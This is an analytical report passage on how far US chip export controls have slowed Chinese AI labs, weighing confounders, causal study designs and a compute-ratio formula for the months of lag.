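The H800, which was nearly as good as the H100 for training, stayed legal for a year. RAND says the Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month of the first rule but didn't stop the sales until October 2023. RAND argues that if the department had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, whose arithmetic is 6.7 times slower. Pre-training on 2,048 of them at the same fraction of peak speed would have taken about a year instead of 54 days, though the H20's faster memory would have saved some of that time.

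DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800s, so their success shows little about how well a lab can do with weak chips. Most other Chinese labs also kept using Western hardware. Epoch AI found that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on it. Smuggling and renting chips abroad kept labs supplied after each legal route closed.

Chinese companies also had time to stockpile before some controls took effect. According to RAND, press reports of a planned American ban on high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, five months before the ban itself. Stockpiles delay a rule's effect on models, so for a year or two afterwards the lag of Chinese models can understate that effect. Sales figures exaggerate the loss of usable computing power, because purchases rise before the rule and collapse after it.

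Chinese labs also learned from American models throughout. All these things made the lag smaller than a real shortage would have. They matter less for the narrower question of how much the rules, as written and enforced, slowed China, because loopholes and leaks were part of that policy.

### How much China would have spent anyway

Money is probably the most important difference between the US and China that the controls didn't create. Estimates of Chinese capital spending, most of which goes to data centers and chips, depend on which companies analysts include.

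| Source of estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | Share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Leading internet companies, all capital spending | $57 billion | no figure | About 10% |
| Bloomberg | Leading internet companies, all capital spending | $37 billion | $66 billion | no figure |
| Rhodium Group | 13 listed companies, AI infrastructure | $68 billion | $139 billion | 15 to 20% |

The UBS estimate comes from Mint, the Bloomberg one from 聯合新聞網's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同*, and the third from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The 2025 figures for Bloomberg and Rhodium are calculated from the growth they expect in 2026, 77 and 103 per cent respectively. Rhodium's estimate covers listed companies, so it presumably leaves out ByteDance, which is private and raised its 2026 budget by at least a quarter (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).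 In all three estimates, American companies spend between five and ten times as much as Chinese ones.

Chinese companies are almost as willing to invest as American ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu put 25 per cent of their revenue into capital spending, compared with 33 per cent at the American cloud companies, according to calculations by the investment bank Jefferies reported by the Chinese finance site JRJ. In the third quarter Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. That was about 40 per cent of its revenue, roughly the same share as Google's. But the Chinese companies are smaller, and their customers pay less for AI. They would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even with no export rules, so blaming the whole lag on the rules overstates their effect.

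A rough comparison supports this. By Epoch AI's count, China has received about 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, which is close to its share of spending. If Chinese companies' spending depended only on their income, the controls would have reduced their computing power only slightly.

But the rules affect spending too. Mint reports that they dissuaded many Chinese companies from trying to build the most advanced AI. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over $35 billion of weaker Nvidia cards, far more than Nvidia expected to supply. Economists call spending a "bad control" in a case like this, because subtracting the part of the lag that comes from lower Chinese spending also subtracts some of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

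Liang Wenfeng's statements show how hard it is to separate the effect of the chip controls from that of limited funding. He used to call the embargo on high-end chips DeepSeek's main constraint, which suggests that the company could have paid for more of them. By November 2026 he was citing a lack of money. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

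Both statements may have been true when he made them. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, V3's official run cost under $6 million. At the same price and V3's speed per chip, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 would cost about $800 million. Scarcity also raises prices, so a shortage of chips can cause a lab to run out of money. In August 2026 Moonshot paid about 4.5 times the American rate for its servers, and at that mark-up the same run would cost about $3.6 billion.

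People close to the labs tend to see chips as the main constraint, while financial analysts tend to point to money. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, told a conference in January 2026 that chip-manufacturing capacity was the main bottleneck, Mint reports. Rhodium's Logan Wright said financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The evidence for 2025 and 2026 favours Yao, since buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for an H200 server. Wright could be right about 2027, as shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their earlier highs, City News Service reports. A slowdown caused by a lack of money could then be mistaken for an effect of the chip rules.

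### People, data, electricity and governments

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that computing power is the only real American advantage and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If so, Chinese labs with equal chips would match or lead American labs, and the measured lag would understate the effect of the shortage. The claim overstates China's position in algorithms, because researchers outside China first published most of the basic methods behind DeepSeek's models. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, adds that Chinese universities publish more AI research but American work gets more citations. The claim about electricity is more plausible, and electricity matters more as data centers grow.

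Washington was also restricting Chinese research in other ways. The China Initiative, which the first Trump administration began in 2018, made research collaboration between the two countries harder to arrange and fund. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that it cut the yearly citations of Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans by 6 per cent, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. The result covers research generally, so the effect on AI labs is unknown and probably small. Any such effect would make the chip controls look slightly more effective than they were.

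Chinese government support offsets part of the controls' effect. Hampton puts subsidies for the domestic chip industry at $48 billion in 2024, which helps replace some of the chips that China can't import. Some of that money is a response to the controls, so a full account of their effects should include it. But because the subsidies also help Chinese labs cope, those labs' progress may overstate how well a lab without such support would do.

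Beijing has also made chips scarcer. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek OCR* reported in October 2025 that the government had banned major technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Kumar and Sahu describe a January 2026 directive to customs agents to block Nvidia's H200, and cite the US commerce secretary's statement in April that Nvidia had sold none to China. Feng says ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its budget partly to follow Beijing's wishes. Lawfare considers Beijing's H200 policy the clearest sign that China isn't in an all-out race to build human-level AI.

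If Beijing's own import restrictions cause part of the chip shortage, the Chinese labs' lag overstates the effect of the American rules. The lag can still show how much scarcity slows progress, whoever caused it. But Beijing presumably restricted imports when it thought its labs could cope, so the delay would be shorter than one from a shortage that came at a worse time.

### Which way each problem pushes

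The table shows how each problem distorts the estimate if the whole lag counts as the effect of scarce computing power.

| Problem | Estimated effect is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| American lead before October 2022 | Too large | Part of the lag is older than the shortage |
| Fast catch-up by newcomers | Too small | The gap shrinks for reasons unrelated to chips |
| Legal chips nearly as good as the H100 | Too small | Labs were only partly short of chips |
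| Smuggling and rental abroad | Too small | Labs had more computing power than the rules suggest |
| Stockpiling | Too small at first | Old chips keep working after sales stop |
| Learning from American models | Too small | American computing power helps Chinese labs too |
| Less capital and lower revenue | Too large | Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips anyway |
| Limits on research collaboration | Slightly too large | Another American policy slows Chinese research |
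| Talent, data and electricity | Unclear, perhaps too small | China may be stronger in some of them |
| Chinese subsidies | Too small | The state replaces some of the missing chips |
| Beijing's import limits | Too large for the US rules | Part of the shortage is China's choice |

More rows are marked "too small" than "too large", but the count means little because the effects differ in size. The American head start and the difference in capital could each account for several months, while the limits on research collaboration probably account for very little.

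### Comparing before and after each rule

Researchers have published very few causal studies of the controls. These measure trade, patents, company accounts or software use, and apparently none credibly estimates how far the chip rules set back Chinese models.

The most obvious design compares the lag before and after each rule. Under the strict way of counting, the lag averaged about 11 months in 2024 and five in 2025. Washington restricted memory exports in December 2024 and the H20 in April 2025, so this comparison would suggest that the controls sped China up by six months. It is much more likely that Chinese labs were still catching up and DeepSeek had an unusually good year. A conference paper, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, has a similar problem. It reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive phases of the Nvidia restrictions. Scores were rising in every leading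 country, so they would have risen even if the restrictions had slowed China down.

The effects of successive rules are also hard to separate. A rule affects models only after labs have used up their chip stocks and finished the training runs they had already planned, which may take a year or more. Washington changed the rules seven times between October 2022 and November 2026, so a new rule often arrived before labs had felt the full effect of the last one.

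The most careful study of the AI controls avoids this by measuring something that responds within weeks. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy dates. Three were chip controls and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law. For projects related to language models, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks. They also compared these projects with software unrelated to language models, to remove changes that affected all of GitHub.

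This is evidence that Chinese developers turned to open software as the controls tightened, but the classification by country is weak. Jin and colleagues had no direct record of where developers were, so they counted activity with an hour of 17 or below as Chinese and later activity as American. If those are UTC hours, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese group also includes Europe's whole working day. Developers may also have copied more projects because of two important Chinese models. 01.AI released Yi-34B 16 days after the October 2023 rule, and DeepSeek released V3 24 days after the December 2024 rule.

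The same study found that China published more papers on efficient AI, relative to the United States, after the 2022 controls. But it compares numbers of papers, so the result could partly reflect general growth in Chinese AI research. Neither measure shows how good the models were.

### Building a comparison country

When no single country is a good comparison, economists sometimes use the synthetic control method, which compares the affected country with a weighted average of several unaffected ones. They choose the weights so that the average matches the affected country's path before the policy. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect.

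This method fails at the first step for Chinese AI because there is no trend from before October 2022 to match. There are also hardly any countries to average, since the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data. An average of Britain, France and Japan would be a poor stand-in for a China with unlimited chips.

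The controls also affected the countries that might be compared with China. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) matched American controls on chip-industry products with monthly trade data. American chip exports fell, but exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Data centers in other countries also gained customers among Chinese firms that couldn't import chips. A comparison country built from these countries' data would therefore reflect some effects of the controls.

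### Comparing firms that depend on the chips to different degrees

The best studies of earlier export controls compare firms inside China. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule listed 77 categories of product, and officials removed 18 of them before it took effect. Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products are the treated group, and those that had imported only the 18 dropped ones are the comparison group. In simplified form, the calculation is:

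outcome = β × (treated firm, 2007 or later) + the firm's usual level + conditions in its county that year + error

The number β is the extra change in the treated firms after the rule. Their imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4 per cent. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Domestic suppliers of the controlled goods applied for more than four times as many related patents as before.

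This design also has a weakness, because officials didn't choose the 18 products at random but considered each one's military use, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it. The authors checked the result with other comparison groups. But research spending and patents measure effort, and a firm that does more research because it has lost a good supplier can still end up with a worse product.

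*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied a different tool, the Entity List, using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. After a listing, revenue fell by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent relative to comparable firms, but the firms' ability to pay their debts didn't change significantly. The paper also cites several recent studies that found more research or patenting after a listing, so a firm can shrink and do more research at once. Averages like these may not apply to AI labs, since Zhipu's revenue grew about twentyfold in 2026 while it was on the list.

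No study of this kind exists for the chip controls, partly because they offer no good equivalent of the 18 dropped products. The H800 and H20 were legal while stronger chips weren't, but the same few companies bought all of them. The labs also depend on the chips to a similar degree, since nearly all trained on Western hardware. They differ in when they bought chips, how many they owned and how much computing power they rented abroad.

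There are also very few labs. Suppose researchers sort the seven main Chinese companies into three that depend heavily on restricted chips and four that depend on them less. Even if the three most dependent companies slowed the most, as expected, the chance of that happening at random would be one in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven. With only the four labs whose dependence on foreign rentals is easiest to compare, sorted into two pairs, the chance would be one in six.

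A lab's exposure to the controls also depends on its own decisions. DeepSeek was less exposed than its rivals partly because High-Flyer bought A100s early. A company with that much foresight may also hire better researchers and choose better projects. If DeepSeek keeps improving while more exposed labs slow down, some of the difference will come from better management, and the comparison will overstate the effect of chips.

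## How many months of delay the chip shortage explains

Researchers have no clean comparison of firms or countries that would isolate the effect of the chip shortage. They can still estimate the lag that a shortage of a given size should cause and compare it with the measured lag of about seven months.

### A formula for the lag

Imagine a leader and a follower with equally good researchers, and suppose the leader has ten times as much computing power. If the leader's computing power grows fivefold every year, then about 17 months ago it had as much as the follower has now. The follower's models today should be about as good as the leader's were then. As a formula:

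lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, g is the factor by which the leader's computing power grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 10 and g = 5, the lag is 12 × 2.30 / 1.61 = 17.2 months. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of R adds the same number of months, just over five at this growth rate. A lab with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be 34 months behind, only twice as far as a lab with a tenth.

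Both inputs are rough. The fivefold growth is Epoch AI's figure for the largest training runs. The tenfold ratio comes from Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Justin Lin of Alibaba put the American labs' advantage at 10 to 100 times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Labs also learn to train models with less computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of this efficiency gain, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and all of them are three- or fourfold a year. If efficiency triples each year while computing power grows fivefold, the leader's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be 10.2 months behind.

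The right value of g depends on how quickly methods spread. It is 15 if the follower already uses the leader's newest methods, and 5 if the follower's methods are as old as the model it is trying to match. Chinese labs learn a good deal from American ones, but American labs publish little about their best work, so g is probably between 5 and 15.

| R | Lag at g = 5 (months) | Lag at g = 15 (months) | Where the ratio comes from |
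|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 7.1 | 4.2 | The ratio that fits a seven-month lag at g = 5 |
| 7 | 14.5 | 8.6 | AI computing power received since 2022, United States against China |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.2 | Anthropic's 2025 spending against MiniMax and Zhipu |
| 100 | 34.3 | 20.4 | Top of Lin's range |

### A missing factor of four

At g = 5, a computing power ratio of 5^(7/12), or 2.6, would cause a seven-month lag. If the real ratio is ten, something makes up for the remaining factor of 3.9. At g = 15, a ratio of 4.9 would cause the same lag, which leaves only a factor of two to explain.

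Distillation could be enough on its own, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold. Skipping experiments could also be enough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower that knew exactly what to build could in principle match those models with a tenth of the budget, but MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on experiments suggests that followers can't skip all of them.

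The ratio of ten may also be too high for the labs that matter most. DeepSeek uses most of its chips for training and leaves much of the serving to other companies, and Alibaba has far more computing power than either startup. Counts of legally sold chips also leave out smuggled and rented ones. Tuning to public benchmarks may make the measured lag shorter than the true one. At g = 5, a true lag of nine months would correspond to a ratio of 3.3, leaving a factor of three unexplained instead of nearly four.

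Nobody can work out from the lag how much each of these contributes, because the lag depends only on their product. For example, the lag is seven months if distillation saves a factor of 3 and everything else together saves a factor of 1.3, but it is also seven months if distillation saves a factor of 1.5 and everything else saves a factor of 2.6.

The lag between a single pair of models can differ much more from the formula's prediction. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1 is a tenth of its guess for o1, so the formula predicts a lag of 10 to 17 months. R1 came out five weeks after o1, and about four months after OpenAI released a preview of it. The guess for o1 may be wrong. The training method was also new, so a lab that adopted it early could make a large gain with little computing power.

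The formula can also divide the lag between the export rules and a lack of money. If Chinese labs would have had a fifth of the American labs' computing power without the rules, and have a tenth with them, the rules doubled the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from five to ten. Their share of the lag is then ln(2) / ln(10), or 30 per cent, which is about five of the 17 predicted months or two of the measured seven. The fifth is an assumption, taken from the top of the range of estimates for Chinese capital spending as a share of American. If a lack of money alone would have held Chinese labs to a tenth, the rules would explain none of the lag.

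### What g leaves out

The fivefold growth rate describes the largest training runs, which have often not produced the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55 times a year. With g = 1.55, a tenfold ratio would cause a lag of more than five years, which is plainly wrong. Including the threefold yearly gain in efficiency reduces the lag to 18 months.

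GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

The reason is the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the later stages could use the new techniques to get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore improve its models faster by scaling up the cheap later stages. Epoch AI expected this approach to work for little more than a year, after which training runs would have to grow again. OpenAI's total spending on research computing also kept growing, from about $5 billion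 in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The formula may work better with total research computing than with final training runs, but far fewer labs publish their totals.

The threefold gain in efficiency is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which mostly run from 3 to 20 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and computing power fivefold, g = 50, and a follower with a tenth of the computing power would be 7.1 months behind. A tenfold shortage would then explain the Chinese lag without any missing factor, if methods spread freely.

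The formula also assumes that a better method helps every lab equally. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the design behind today's language models with an older one. The newer design reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for large models, a lab with few chips gains less from a published method than the lab that published it. But these training runs were about a hundred million times smaller than DeepSeek V3's.

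### How fast followers catch up

Followers seem to gain efficiency faster than the leader, partly by learning from its models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), measured this for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median, and by a factor of nearly 60 in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

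For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute, which works out to a 15-fold reduction per year. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its compute figure leaves out everything after pre-training.

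If the formula uses catch-up efficiency instead of the threefold gain, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is 6.3 months behind when efficiency improves 16-fold a year and 4.8 months behind when it improves 60-fold. If frontier compute grows only 1.55-fold a year instead of fivefold, the lags are 8.6 and 6.1 months. The measured lag of seven months is well inside the range of 4.8 to 8.6 months.

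That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The catch-up rate is based partly on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the prediction of the Chinese labs' speed partly depends on that speed. The rates also vary widely between scores, from 2 times a year at one to 30,000 at another. The fit for the 30,000 score begins with xAI's Grok 3, which was followed within days by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that took far less computing power to train, though AI training hadn't become many times more efficient in those few days. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another large and inefficient model, lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and doesn't change the median.

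A critic in the comments noted that later models are more likely to have trained on benchmark-like material, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more compute to answer each question. The second point matters especially for Chinese labs, since a model that takes little compute to train but writes long answers needs chips to serve users, which these labs lack. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed for a fixed score to fall about 13-fold in the following year. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

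### Whether the effect is still to come

Supporters of the controls argue that seven months is only the start. An article in The Wire China says the rules need time to take effect, and gives DeepSeek's early stock of A100s as an example. In the formula, this is a claim that R will grow. If the leader's computing power grows by a factor g each year and the follower's by a smaller factor h, the lag lengthens every year by

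12 × (1 − ln(h) / ln(g)) months

A follower whose stock of chips never grew would fall another 12 months behind each year. With g = 5 and h = 3, the lag would grow by 3.8 months a year, and with h = 4 it would grow by 1.7 months.

There are good reasons to expect R to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a similar range. If R grew in the same proportion, from 10 to 34, the predicted lag would rise by nine months at g = 5 or five months at g = 15. Training runs are also using more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites forecasts that a single model will need millions by 2030. A country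 with a few million H100-equivalents in total could have matched GPT-4's training run many times over, but might not manage even one run of the size forecast for 2030.

So far the lag has barely moved in the way this argument predicts. On the strict count, it averaged five months in 2025 and six and a half in the first part of 2026. That rise would fit h = 4, but it is small, and much of it depends on how unusual DeepSeek-R1 was. The latest scores show no sudden widening. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August 2026, was 4.9 months behind the first stronger American model. An updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 13 August, was 6.2 months behind, compared with 8.5 for the April version.

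Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power hadn't changed much by April 2026 and that this is why the lag hadn't either. This is unsurprising, since Chinese labs could rent Blackwell chips abroad. The difference between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's matters much more to a lab that has to train on Huawei's, and few had to before the November 2026 rule. The record up to August 2026 is therefore consistent with the delayed-effect argument but gives it very little support.

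Other observers doubt that R will grow as much as chip plans suggest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because rising demand makes the controls hard to enforce. Huawei's chips had also been improving faster than Nvidia's. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the leading Western chip could do three times as many 16-bit operations per second as Huawei's best, down from about ten times in 2018. Epoch AI still expected limited production, poor yields and weak software to put China at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

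The gap could also widen without any change in R. Companies with the strongest models can use them to speed up their own research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter more within a few years.

Even if Chinese labs fell further behind the frontier, they would still eventually be able to reach any particular capability. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes James Sanders of CNAS, who says that pushing the frontier takes more and more computing power while reaching any given level takes less and less. If a government is worried about one dangerous capability, the controls only delay Chinese labs from reaching it, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the computing power needed falls.

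### Slower growth everywhere

A worldwide limit on computing power would affect the leader as well. The catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year would then not apply, because they measure how fast labs repeat what someone else has already done. The relevant rate would be how fast methods improve at the frontier, where labs have no one ahead to follow.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this case. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. In the model, it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and methods improve only as fast as labs can run experiments, which also require computing power. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's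 research computing had grown at steady rates up to 2025, so the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, and halving growth in computing power halves growth in the time horizon. If the model counts researchers as well as experiments, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 per cent instead.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, their model predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are based on trends up to 2025, and the evidence for the model's central assumption is thin. The researchers tested it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line that flattened a little at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer.

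In the same model, suppose every lab in the world suddenly had a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and computing power then kept growing fivefold a year. If methods depend on experiments as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay to new capabilities would eventually reach 17 months, the time computing power takes to grow tenfold. If methods kept improving threefold a year regardless, the delay would be 10 months. China's labs have about a tenth of the computing power but can learn from the leader, and they are about seven months behind.

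Unlike a single cut, slower growth in computing power causes a delay that keeps getting longer. If computing power grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, a year's worth of progress would take 24 months in the model without researchers. It would take about 17 months if methods kept improving threefold a year.

There are two main reasons to expect a worldwide limit on computing power to slow progress more than the chip shortage has slowed China. First, most of what seems to account for the missing factor of four, including distilled answers, published methods and rented chips, came from labs and countries that were not short of computing power. Under a worldwide limit there would be nobody to borrow from. Second, labs would have less computing power for experiments. One commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued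 that without cheaper computing power, most clever new methods would never have appeared, because researchers would not have done the trial and error behind them.

The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that the whole field would focus on efficiency, including the best-paid researchers, who now have less need to do so. Epoch AI thinks scarcity already pushes labs to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a lab with a huge training run has more to lose if an idea fails. Epoch also attributes much of the recent progress in software to better training data, which may depend less on chips. GPT-5 shows that a leading lab can improve its best model while using less compute for the final training run.

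GPT-5 is poor evidence about a real shortage, though, because OpenAI's total research computing nearly doubled in the year it came out. The Chinese labs are better evidence, but most of the methods they used to save compute came from outside China before the controls began. A worldwide limit would probably slow progress by more than the Chinese lag suggests, perhaps by 10 to 17 months for a tenfold cut. That range assumes fivefold growth, which there is some reason to doubt based on the years since GPT-4.

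The effect of a limit would also depend on what it caps. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a cap on the size of single training runs would leave most of the rest free for experiments, and methods could keep improving. A cap on the number of chips, which is the case Whitfill and colleagues model, would reduce the computing available for both final runs and experiments.
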